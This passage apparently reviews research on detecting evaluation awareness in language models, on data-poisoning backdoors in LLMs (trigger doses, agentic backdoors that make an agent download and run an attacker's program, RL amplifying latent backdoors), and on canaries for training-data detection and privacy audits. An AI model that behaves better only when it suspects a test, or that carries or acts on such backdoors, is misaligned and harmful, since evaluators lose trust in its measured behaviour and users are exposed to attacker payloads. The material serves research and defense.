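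Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing made a large one. The direction depended on whether the stated objective was correct. These results may be compatible with peralice's, whose added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The null result doesn't show that suspecting a test is harmless, because an agent that already suspects one learns nothing from being told about it.

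The OpenAI result is a problem for any marker that stands only for "evaluation". Such a marker could correctly show that the model suspects it is being tested without showing what the model believes the test is for, and that belief drives its behaviour.

### Elm for deployment, esk for evaluation

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to associate the arbitrary token "elm" with deployment and another, "esk", with evaluation. Training the model on examples, with "esk" after exam questions and "elm" after everyday requests, would have been the most straightforward method, but it would have taught the model the researchers' opinion of which prompts look like tests. A good score would then have shown only that the model could sort prompts the way they did.

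They therefore trained it on text that discusses evaluation and deployment as concepts. They used OpenAI's o3 model to fill in task templates, such as requests to summarise an article or a podcast, with realistic material about one or the other. Each reply in the training data began with the matching token. None of the material gave examples of queries typical of either situation. The model could learn from this to write "esk" before summarising a podcast about AI testing, but not that a school maths problem is probably part of a test. If "esk" became more likely after such a problem, the model would have had to make that connection itself.

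The test prompts came from standard datasets. Some are typical evaluations, such as the ARC science questions and the GSM8K maths problems, while others, such as WildChat, are typical of deployment. Several had features of both, and the researchers labelled those by their own judgement. For each prompt x they computed the difference between the two probabilities at the first token of the reply:

D(x) = p("elm" | x) − p("esk" | x)

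They classified a prompt as deployment if D(x) was above a threshold d, and as evaluation otherwise. After they tuned d, about 65% of the classifications matched the prompts' labels. The post doesn't say whether they tuned d on the same prompts they scored. If they did, the 65% is a little too high.

The exception was a role-play dataset, which the researchers had labelled as evaluation but the probe tended to classify as deployment. When they asked the model directly about examples from each dataset, its answers mostly agreed with their labels and were least certain for role-play. They concluded that the model might take role-play for deployment. If so, their label was wrong and the probe works better than the 65% figure suggests.

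That may be right, but the score relies on labels that describe where a prompt came from, while the probe is supposed to detect what the model believes about it. If the model's beliefs were mistaken, a perfect probe would get many labels wrong. But if researchers can explain an error by saying that the model believed something else, the labels no longer test the probe. Here the only independent evidence about the model's belief came from asking it, a method the researchers had already called unreliable and used only as a rough check.

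Some of the successes may also have a simpler explanation. Each label applies to a whole dataset, and the evaluation datasets contain many short, self-contained maths and science questions, while the deployment datasets contain ordinary chat. Anything that made "esk" more likely after an exam question would have raised the score, even if the model had no belief about being tested. Li and colleagues found a comparable effect in their transcripts of real use. Differences in which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, when ideally they would have accounted for none.

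### What happened when the tokens were swapped

Before any training on the tokens, GPT-4.1 was already more likely to produce "esk" than "elm" when responding to questions from GSM8K and from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Both are evaluation datasets, and "esk" stood for evaluation and "elm" for deployment, so this preference favoured the right answer. To find out how much it had helped, Betley and colleagues trained another model with the meanings reversed, and accuracy fell to 50%.

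A threshold can correct for a preference that is equally strong on every prompt, because raising or lowering d cancels it. The preference causes trouble only if it is stronger on some kinds of prompt than on others. Suppose that the learned link adds L percentage points to an accuracy of 50%, and that the original preference adds P points when it agrees with the labels and subtracts P when it disagrees. The two runs then give two equations:

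L + P = 65 − 50 = 15

L − P = 50 − 50 = 0

Adding them gives 2L = 15, so L = 7.5 and P = 7.5. On this calculation, half of the first run's improvement over guessing came from training and half from a coincidence in the choice of tokens. If GPT-4.1 had had no preference between the two tokens, the probe would have been right about 57.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the two effects add. Accuracies don't generally add, since a model that is already right 95% of the time can't gain another 7.5 points, but this matters little at these low levels. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the effects add to the distance between the curves, the answer is 57.6%.

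A more serious weakness is the assumption that both models learned the link equally well. Training the second model worked against its existing preference, so it may have learned the link less well. In that case, the link's effect on the first model was larger than 7.5 points. Two training runs can also differ by chance, and the post describes only one in each direction.

The error could also go the other way. Suppose half the prompts were evaluations and the researchers tuned the threshold again for the second model. They could then always reach 50% by setting d so high that every prompt counted as evaluation. Even a probe that pointed in the wrong direction would score 50%, and the second equation would become L − P ≤ 0. L could then be anything from 0 to 7.5. If L were 0, the model would have learned nothing useful and the original preference would have produced the whole 65%.

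The simplest way to settle this would be to run the test on GPT-4.1 before training and record how accurately its existing preference sorts the prompts. That would measure P directly. The two trained models could also be combined. If ℓ is the learned signal for a prompt and r is the original preference for "elm" over "esk", both measured as logarithms of probability ratios, then

first model: ln(p(elm) / p(esk)) = ℓ + r

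swapped model: ln(p(esk) / p(elm)) = ℓ − r

Averaging the two scores cancels the preference and leaves ℓ. This again assumes that both models learned equally well, but it corrects each prompt separately, whereas the calculation with accuracies only splits up the total.

### Trying to convince a model that it is not being tested

Steering could be even more useful than probing here. An evaluator would run the same test twice, first with a marker for deployment in the prompts and then with a marker for evaluation. If the model behaved differently, its good behaviour would depend partly on whether it thought someone was testing it. Plain words can't replace the markers, because a suspicious model would expect a test to include a message such as "this is not a test".

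Betley and colleagues tried several versions of the training, some with very diverse data. The markers had some effect, though not a strong one. The researchers had wanted a model that was less suspicious than the original GPT-4.1, but every fine-tuned version was more inclined to say that it was being evaluated, whichever marker was in the prompt. This did not surprise them, since they had trained the models on a lot of text about testing and evaluation.

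Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model says it is being tested on 20% of prompts, and the fine-tuned model says so on 40% with the deployment marker and 60% with the evaluation marker. The 20-point gap between the markers would show that the marker works. But even with the deployment marker, the fine-tuned model would say it is being tested twice as often as the original, so it would be a poor guide to what the original does with real users. A copy fine-tuned on the same text without markers would show how much of the increase comes from the subject matter, but the post mentions no such copy.

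Researchers with access to a model's activations have had more success. Li and colleagues cite several experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which changing the internal directions associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. This method doesn't require training the model on text about evaluations, so it avoids the problem that spoiled the markers.

### Measures that plant nothing

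An evaluator can also test the original model for evaluation awareness by comparing the probabilities it gives to ordinary words such as "evaluation" and "deployment" at the start of its reply. Betley and colleagues tried this and thought it worked to some extent.

One of them gave more detail in a comment under the post. They used the tokens "deploy" and "eval", because the longer words might not be single tokens. They compared the two with the cruder logit-bias method described earlier. If the biases are b₁ and b₂ and the model always chooses the most probable token, it writes "deploy" when

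ln(p(deploy) / p(eval)) > b₂ − b₁

so changing one bias while holding the other fixed moves the classification threshold.

The comment then gives GPT-4.1's accuracy as 65% on the datasets described in the post and 67% "when we poisoned with" the tokens "deploy" and "eval". It is unclear which experiment the 65% refers to. The researcher had just described the untrained method in answer to a question about it, which suggests that 65% is the original model's accuracy. But the "elm" and "esk" result was also about 65%, and the researcher may have been repeating it. In that case, the 67% would come from planting the link again with meaningful tokens, and the comment would give no figure for the untrained method.

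If 65% is the untrained baseline, planting "elm" and "esk" gained nothing over reading two words that were already there. Otherwise, this exchange doesn't show whether planting helped. The two-point difference is too small to mean much in either case, because even with 1,000 prompts each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Meaningless markers are meant to avoid a problem with ordinary words, which can become more likely for reasons unrelated to testing. For example, a maths problem that begins "Evaluate the integral" could make "eval" more likely. Some words are also more common than others, and the commenter who had asked about the method worried that adding more ordinary words, such as "test" and "real", would distort the results in unexpected ways. But "esk" also had a connection with exam questions, which was unexplained, whereas an evaluator can at least guess why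 a real word might have one.

Betley and colleagues also suggested prefilling the reply, which means writing its first words for the model. After "This looks like I am being...", the evaluator would measure the probability of "tested" or "evaluated". These words would be much more likely there than at the start of a reply, so their probabilities would be easier to read. But the prefilled words already express suspicion, which partly brings back the problem with asking. The post gives no results for this method.

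The same commenter was comparing ways to measure evaluation awareness without access to a model's internals, and had so far had the most success with an open question. The model first answers the prompt as usual. The evaluator then asks what the user's motive was, without mentioning evaluations, and a second model checks the reply for signs that the first one suspected a test. Because the question comes after the answer, it can't affect the behaviour under test. The method depends on the model giving its honest opinion, and the commenter doesn't report how accurate it is.

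White-box probes use a model's activations, so they don't require asking it a question. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) distinguished tests from real use based on the activations of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to detect evaluations grows as a power law with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models tested, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

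These probes have a version of the problem that Betley and colleagues tried to avoid. They learn from prompts labelled as evaluation or deployment, so they may recognise exam questions without detecting any belief about being tested. Anthropic's audit score is more demanding because it requires a connection between the internal state and something the model did, but it relies on a judge to decide whether that connection exists.

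An accuracy of 65% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71 if the classes are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width. That is close to the minimum reported for the six models with white-box probes, and below the 0.76 to 0.89 that Li and colleagues got by asking. This isn't a fair comparison, because the models and prompts were different and most of the models that Li and colleagues tested are newer than GPT-4.1. Still, a method that requires fine-tuning should probably do better than asking a single question, unless the evaluator has good reason to think that the question is distorting the answers.

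### Why the researchers stopped

Betley and colleagues said that several problems together had made them give up. Their results outside toy settings were weak, and they doubted that they could detect evaluation awareness better than simple methods such as comparing word probabilities. Steering had made the models more suspicious. They also worried that a marker's signal might come from the training that planted the marker rather than from what the original model believed, a problem that white-box probes don't have.

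Another difficulty was that the results depend heavily on the choice of marker and on how the training text conveys the concept, and there are many options for each. The researchers couldn't be sure what the model had learned from their data, since "elm" might have become linked to some accidental feature of the texts about deployment. Finding a method that worked well would have taken many experiments, and they thought the results were unlikely to be strong enough to justify a paper.

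They also lacked a good deceptive model for testing lie detectors, and said they might return to the project if one appeared, perhaps within a year. The 13 models that Cooney, Africa and Irving have since released partly meet that need, although they were built to hide specific facts, not to behave differently when tested.

The researchers still thought the idea was sound and did not want to discourage others from pursuing it. They acknowledged that they might be wrong about some of the problems, or that someone might find a clever way around them.

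## Harmless triggers as a measure of how easily training data can be poisoned

Betley and colleagues planted markers to find out what a model believed, whereas researchers who study data poisoning plant triggers to measure how much altered data it takes to install a backdoor and how much further training the backdoor survives. They usually make the trigger produce something harmless, such as gibberish or a switch from English to German.

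### Why gibberish and German

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, used both payloads because they could measure the effects during pretraining. They couldn't do this with obedience to dangerous requests, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse and continues a harmful text with or without the trigger.

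A change of language is also easy to score because a simple program can recognise German. A more capable model doesn't score higher just for being capable, as it can when a judge rates how harmful an answer is.

Security researchers call the gibberish payload a denial-of-service attack, because an attacker could use it to make a model useless on chosen texts. It does no damage in a research model that nobody relies on.

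### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every version with three random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

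A poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text that it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

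perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text became noticeably worse. No backdoor succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 they succeeded at every model size. By the end of training, the increase with 250 documents was above 200, so any threshold between 50 and 200 would have given the same results.

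The measure has other weaknesses. An average increase of 200 could mean that the perplexity of every continuation rose by 200, or that one in ten rose by 2,000 and the rest stayed normal. If a model got stuck repeating a single word, its output would have very low perplexity but be just as useless. The gibberish results therefore can't be converted into an attack success rate (ASR) and compared with other experiments.

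The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. That is about 22 times their share for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the backdoor worked in both. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length, over 600 times as many as were needed.

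The experiment tested only three doses, so it can't locate the threshold precisely. The final results would look the same if the threshold were 110 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. Measurements taken during training narrow this down somewhat. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor started working in models of all sizes after they had seen similar numbers of those documents.

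### What the switch to German adds

Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so for the German payload the researchers started from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and mixed in text that switched to German after the trigger. They varied how many poisoned samples a batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared, where a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights.

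Between poisoning rates of 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But when the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed to see more of them in total. They suspect that learning the link takes a certain number of successive updates, so the model learns less from 100 samples in one batch than from 100 spread over ten. An attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the training data, so this matters more to an evaluator who wants to plant a link efficiently.

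The German payload also let the researchers measure near-trigger accuracy. In one experiment they trained the model on a few batches of entirely poisoned text. Clean accuracy didn't change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat because the model sometimes switched to German after a string that merely resembled the trigger. When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 1, while the ASR declined slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise before weakening it much. An evaluator who tests a model immediately after planting a trigger may underestimate how precise the backdoor will soon become.

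How fast a backdoor fades is hard to predict from its initial strength. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures of clean and poisoned data that had all brought the attack success rate close to 1, and the backdoors faded at different rates under clean training. One dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They declined to draw conclusions about the cause from three cases.

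Training directly against the payload worked much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples brought the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and the rate for the poisoned Pythia model fell to nearly 0. The test is a fair model of training against dangerous requests, because developers know in advance that they want the model to refuse them. It is less informative about payloads that developers haven't thought of.

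### When clean data makes a trigger stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. If the number of poisoned samples is what matters, extra clean data should weaken a backdoor slightly or do nothing. Clarke and colleagues told an open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

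(That number lists can carry a preference for German at all is an odd effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the output of another copy of itself. Clarke and colleagues got similar results without it, including in a small image classifier.)

The extra training steps don't explain the change, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can attribute the German to the task. The clean lists have the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trained model shows after the trigger is

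L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changes tied to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) raises L to 0.76.

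As n_c grows, the last term disappears and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may reconcile the two sets of results, because Souly and colleagues may have been working in the range where more clean data no longer makes a difference. Their pretraining data always had plenty of contrasting text, and when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests, they included one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example.

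The formula doesn't cover every case. Clarke and colleagues found that very large amounts of clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments were spread much more thinly than that and still worked. *Homeopathic Learning* covers only fine-tuning, mostly of two small models, so it is unclear whether pretraining behaves differently or the gibberish link is easier to learn. Either way, an evaluator who tests poisoned examples without clean ones could wrongly conclude that the poisoned examples do nothing.

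### From pretraining to working agents

Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive everything a developer does to a model before release. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a harmful payload, a command that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line, in three stages: fine-tuning on example replies, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and makes high-reward attempts more likely.

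One kind of trigger was a string of rare characters hidden in text that came with an unrelated task, and the other was a certain kind of ordinary file path in the user's request. The main result is an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% for the largest model with the file path. But Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the payload. The table gives the ASR and the share of single replies that contained the payload, both measured after the last stage of training and averaged over three seeds.

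| Parameters | File path, any of 32 replies | File path, single replies | Rare string, any of 32 replies | Rare string, single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the first measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for estimating danger, but ASR usually refers to success in a single reply, so 50.9% is the figure to compare with other experiments.

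The rare string's success seems to depend heavily on the surrounding text. It worked in 1.8% of replies overall. If it had been equally effective on every prompt, it would have worked at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²), but it did so on only 10.5%. On those prompts, it worked in roughly one reply in six.

Models trained without poisoned data never produced the payload, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to prompts without the trigger. The backdoor's strength varied a lot between seeds, though. For the middle-sized model with the file path, the three runs ended at rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

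Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file path, the any-of-32 figure was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so testing at that point would have made the backdoor look much weaker. Tests that use gibberish or German avoid this problem because they do not need that format.

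Differences in later training may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-total removal of the German backdoor from Pythia. Souly and colleagues trained their models to do the opposite of the payload. Hu and colleagues gave theirs general training that did not target the planted command, so perhaps nothing in it contradicted the link.

The dose also differed. In a run with the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish. The finished agent gave the payload at least once on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full dose with the same seed. A run with twenty times the lowest dose gave 0.8%. These rates represent 14 and 8 successes on about 1,000 prompts, each from a single run, so the higher rate at the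 lower dose is probably noise. The results do show that a weak link can form at very low doses, since the payload never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

An amount of poison that is more than enough for gibberish is therefore barely enough for this command. The two studies differ in payload, trigger, measure of success and later training, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap. Putting a gibberish trigger and a harmful one through the same training would help narrow it down. The style of the poisoned documents also matters. When Hu and colleagues used a different style but kept the same file path, dose and model size, they got 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

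### Payloads that earn a reward

A backdoor can also become more effective during clean training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 0 and 0.2%, so low that most tests would have missed the backdoor. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no change to its data or rewards, then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others.

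The tool always gave the right answer, so consulting it earned a higher reward than the model's own attempts. A behaviour with a rate of 0.2% occurs about once in 500 attempts, and reinforcement learning typically involves many thousands. If each round of training doubled the odds of the behaviour, nine rounds would raise its rate from 0.2% to about 50%. When the measured rate is 0%, the true rate is probably small but positive, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model occasionally does.

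Reinforcement learning has no such effect on a payload that earns no reward. It changed little in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, found the same for strong backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 84.1% to 83.8% in one with 9 billion. The runs lasted only 12 and 22 steps, so they don't rule out the backdoors fading slowly.

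Gibberish or an answer in the wrong language would fail almost any graded task, so the usual harmless payloads can't reveal this kind of growth. An evaluator who found that a trigger for gibberish faded during reinforcement learning might be falsely reassured. To test for growth with a harmless payload that training would reward, an evaluator could plant a link between an arbitrary phrase and a harmless tool that gives correct answers, then record how often the model uses the tool after each stage of training. It is also unknown whether reinforcement learning can revive a faint link from pretraining, because Zhang planted the backdoor during fine-tuning.

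### Which findings carry over to harmful payloads

The best evidence on this comes from experiments that tested harmless and harmful payloads in the same model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger and, separately, to obey harmful requests after one. In both cases the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data varied greatly. They found the same for harmful requests in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One Llama model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, obeyed 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

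For the German payload in GPT-3.5-turbo, they fitted an equation to the results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this equation, reaching an ASR of 80% takes 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. These numbers are too low, since the actual runs needed between 50 and 90, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. But the equation illustrates how little a hundredfold increase in clean data matters. This finding seems to hold for harmful payloads too, at least in fine-tuning, so a developer shouldn't assume that a dataset is safe because untrusted documents make up a tiny percentage of it.

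The figure of 250 documents applies to gibberish output under one training recipe and is not a general threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to obey harmful requests. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also had a large effect. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of examples needed for an 80% attack success rate on the German task rose from 20 to 90.

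Even harmless payloads differ widely in how easily they can be planted. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The models learned to mention something arbitrary, such as the year 1997 or Guatemala, whenever they did a certain task, such as writing a poem, without any trigger phrase. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 34% when replies were 100 words long to 12% when they were 1,000 words long. Mentioning the item five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the ASR. Eleven of the 12 models passed 70% in the most vulnerable of their 16 settings, but the average across models and settings was 38.8%. Since ten poisoned examples can produce such different results with harmless payloads, there is little reason to expect gibberish and a dangerous command to need the same number of poisoned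 examples.

The effect of model size depends on what the experimenters hold constant. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and found larger models easier to poison. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of training data along with model size, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same. Both results could be right if larger models learn a rare link more readily and the extra clean data roughly cancels that advantage. The *PoisonForge* experiments found no consistent relationship with size, but they compared finished models from different developers, which differ in many other ways. The largest model that Hu's or Souly's group pretrained has 13 billion parameters, so any estimate for today's leading models is an extrapolation.

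## Random answers and canaries that reveal what a model was trained on

Poisoning researchers know which documents their models trained on, but the owner of a news archive or a benchmark usually doesn't know this about a commercial model. The owner can, however, plant a unique random item, called a canary, in their data before release and later test models for it to recognise those trained on the data. The name refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

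A canary is useful as evidence because it is drawn at random, so an evaluator can calculate how likely a model is to match it by luck. If the canary is a number drawn from a million equally likely possibilities, a model that has never trained on it has a one-in-a-million chance of matching it in a single guess. The evaluator can't do this calculation for a hand-picked word like "vonk", because nobody knows how likely a model is to favour that word without having trained on it.

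### Exposure

The method comes from research on privacy. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model on the text. When they typed the start of the sentence, including the first few digits, the model completed the number.

A model can also memorise a secret without readily writing it. In another experiment, researchers added "The random number is 281265017" to the news text used to train a model. They then computed the probability that the trained model gave to the sentence with each possible nine-digit number. The inserted number ranked first out of a billion. Yet someone who typed "The random number is" and took the most likely digit each time would not have found it, because the most likely first digit was 0 rather than 2.

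Their measure, exposure, therefore depends only on the secret's rank among the N secrets that they could have drawn:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

With a million possible secrets, the top-ranked one has an exposure of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The one ranked thousandth has about 10 bits (19.9 − 10.0), and one in the middle of the list has 1 bit.

Exposure also works as a significance test. If the model never trained on the secret, the randomly drawn secret is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of an exposure of e bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵉ. For 10 bits, that is about one in a thousand.

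Carlini and colleagues used the measure on Smart Compose, a Google model that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. They inserted random phrases between one and 10,000 times into training data of about a billion sequences. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure, and those inserted 10,000 times reached about 10. Carlini and colleagues describe this as making the canary 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, which is a little loose because exposure is calculated from a phrase's rank, not from a ratio of probabilities. An exposure of 10 means that about one random phrase in a thousand was at least as likely as the canary.

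### Where the known false positive rate comes from

A newspaper trying to convince a judge that a company trained a model on its articles could show that they are unusually predictable to the model compared with articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so the older ones might be more predictable even if the model wasn't trained on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no test of this kind can have a known false positive rate. Measuring the rate would require training the same model again without the articles, which an outsider can't do.

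A random draw makes retraining unnecessary. The newspaper draws an identifier uniformly from a set X, prints it in an article, and later claims that the model trained on it if it ranks among the model's k likeliest identifiers. Then

false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

To see why, take any model that has had no contact with the identifier. At most k identifiers can be in its top k, so the newspaper's random draw had at most a k/|X| chance of landing on one of them. This holds even if the model ranks some numbers far above others, because the draw did not depend on the model's rankings. With a billion possible identifiers, a claim based on a rank in the top ten million has a false positive rate of at most 1%.

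The bound fails if the model can learn the randomly chosen text from a source other than the one being tested. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" than to "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone", because so many people have written about Harry Potter. A canary should therefore be text that nobody has a reason to repeat, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code.

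The best-known canary in AI doesn't meet this condition. It is a unique string that the creators of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models published in 2022, added so that developers could filter the tests out of their training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, they also meant the string to appear in discussions of the benchmark. That helps with filtering, but a model that can recite the string may have trained only on the discussions.

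Tests without a random target can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. In one popular test, evaluators give a model the beginning of a benchmark problem and check whether it completes the rest word for word. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tried this with seven open models on 30 competition problems newer than any of the models. When given the first 80% of each problem, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly. Such problems often end with a short request like "Find m+n", which a model can guess. The models made no exact matches when given 60% or less, so evaluators can avoid these false positives, but only by first running the test on similar problems that the models can't have seen.

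### Canaries in privacy audits

Companies that fine-tune models on private data use canaries to estimate how much the models could leak. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails from the former energy company Enron. As canaries, they had a language model write imitation emails, using a setting that makes unusual words more common. They added 3,000 of these to the training data and held out another 3,000 for comparison.

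In a reconstruction attack, the auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checks whether it can supply the next ten. In a membership inference attack, the auditor already has the whole text and only has to guess whether the model trained on it. Mitchell and colleagues score each canary c by how much fine-tuning raised its probability:

s(c) = ln p_after(c) − ln p_before(c)

The held-out canaries show what scores to expect when a model hasn't been trained on a canary. An auditor can set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the held-out canaries, then count how many of the inserted ones it flags. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, recommends this over the AUC, which can be misleading.

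The result can expose a false privacy guarantee. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect a model, and a smaller value of its parameter ε means a stricter limit. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that, under this limit, an attack can flag inserted canaries at most exp(ε) times as often as it flags held-out ones. If ε = 1 and an attack flags 1% of held-out canaries, it can flag at most 2.7% of inserted ones. If an audit flagged 50% of inserted canaries at the same 1% rate, ε would have to be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, apart from sampling error.

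Some companies release only synthetic text that a fine-tuned model has written. To audit such text, Mitchell and colleagues train a second model on it and check that model for the original canaries. This can detect an influence spread too thinly across the dataset to show in any single passage.

The design of a canary greatly affects these measurements. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' queries. In 64 canaries, the reply also had to give a four-digit code, so the maximum exposure was log₂ 10,000, or 13.3. When the customer's message also contained the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. When the researchers removed the code from the message, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. With the code in the message, the model only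 had to learn to copy it. The researchers confirmed this by putting new codes in the messages, and the model copied every one.

A canary's exposure also depends on how often other canaries appear in the training data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.3 when the data also contained canaries that appeared more often. Moving eight repetitions from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.7 to 13.3 with a constant learning rate, but lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3 with a learning rate that declined during training.

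Canaries can also weaken one another's signals. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) presents a way to choose canaries that interfere less, though audits based on a single training run remain weaker than those based on several. The random draw controls false positives in all these cases, but an auditor can't use it to determine how well canary results predict the leakage of real records.

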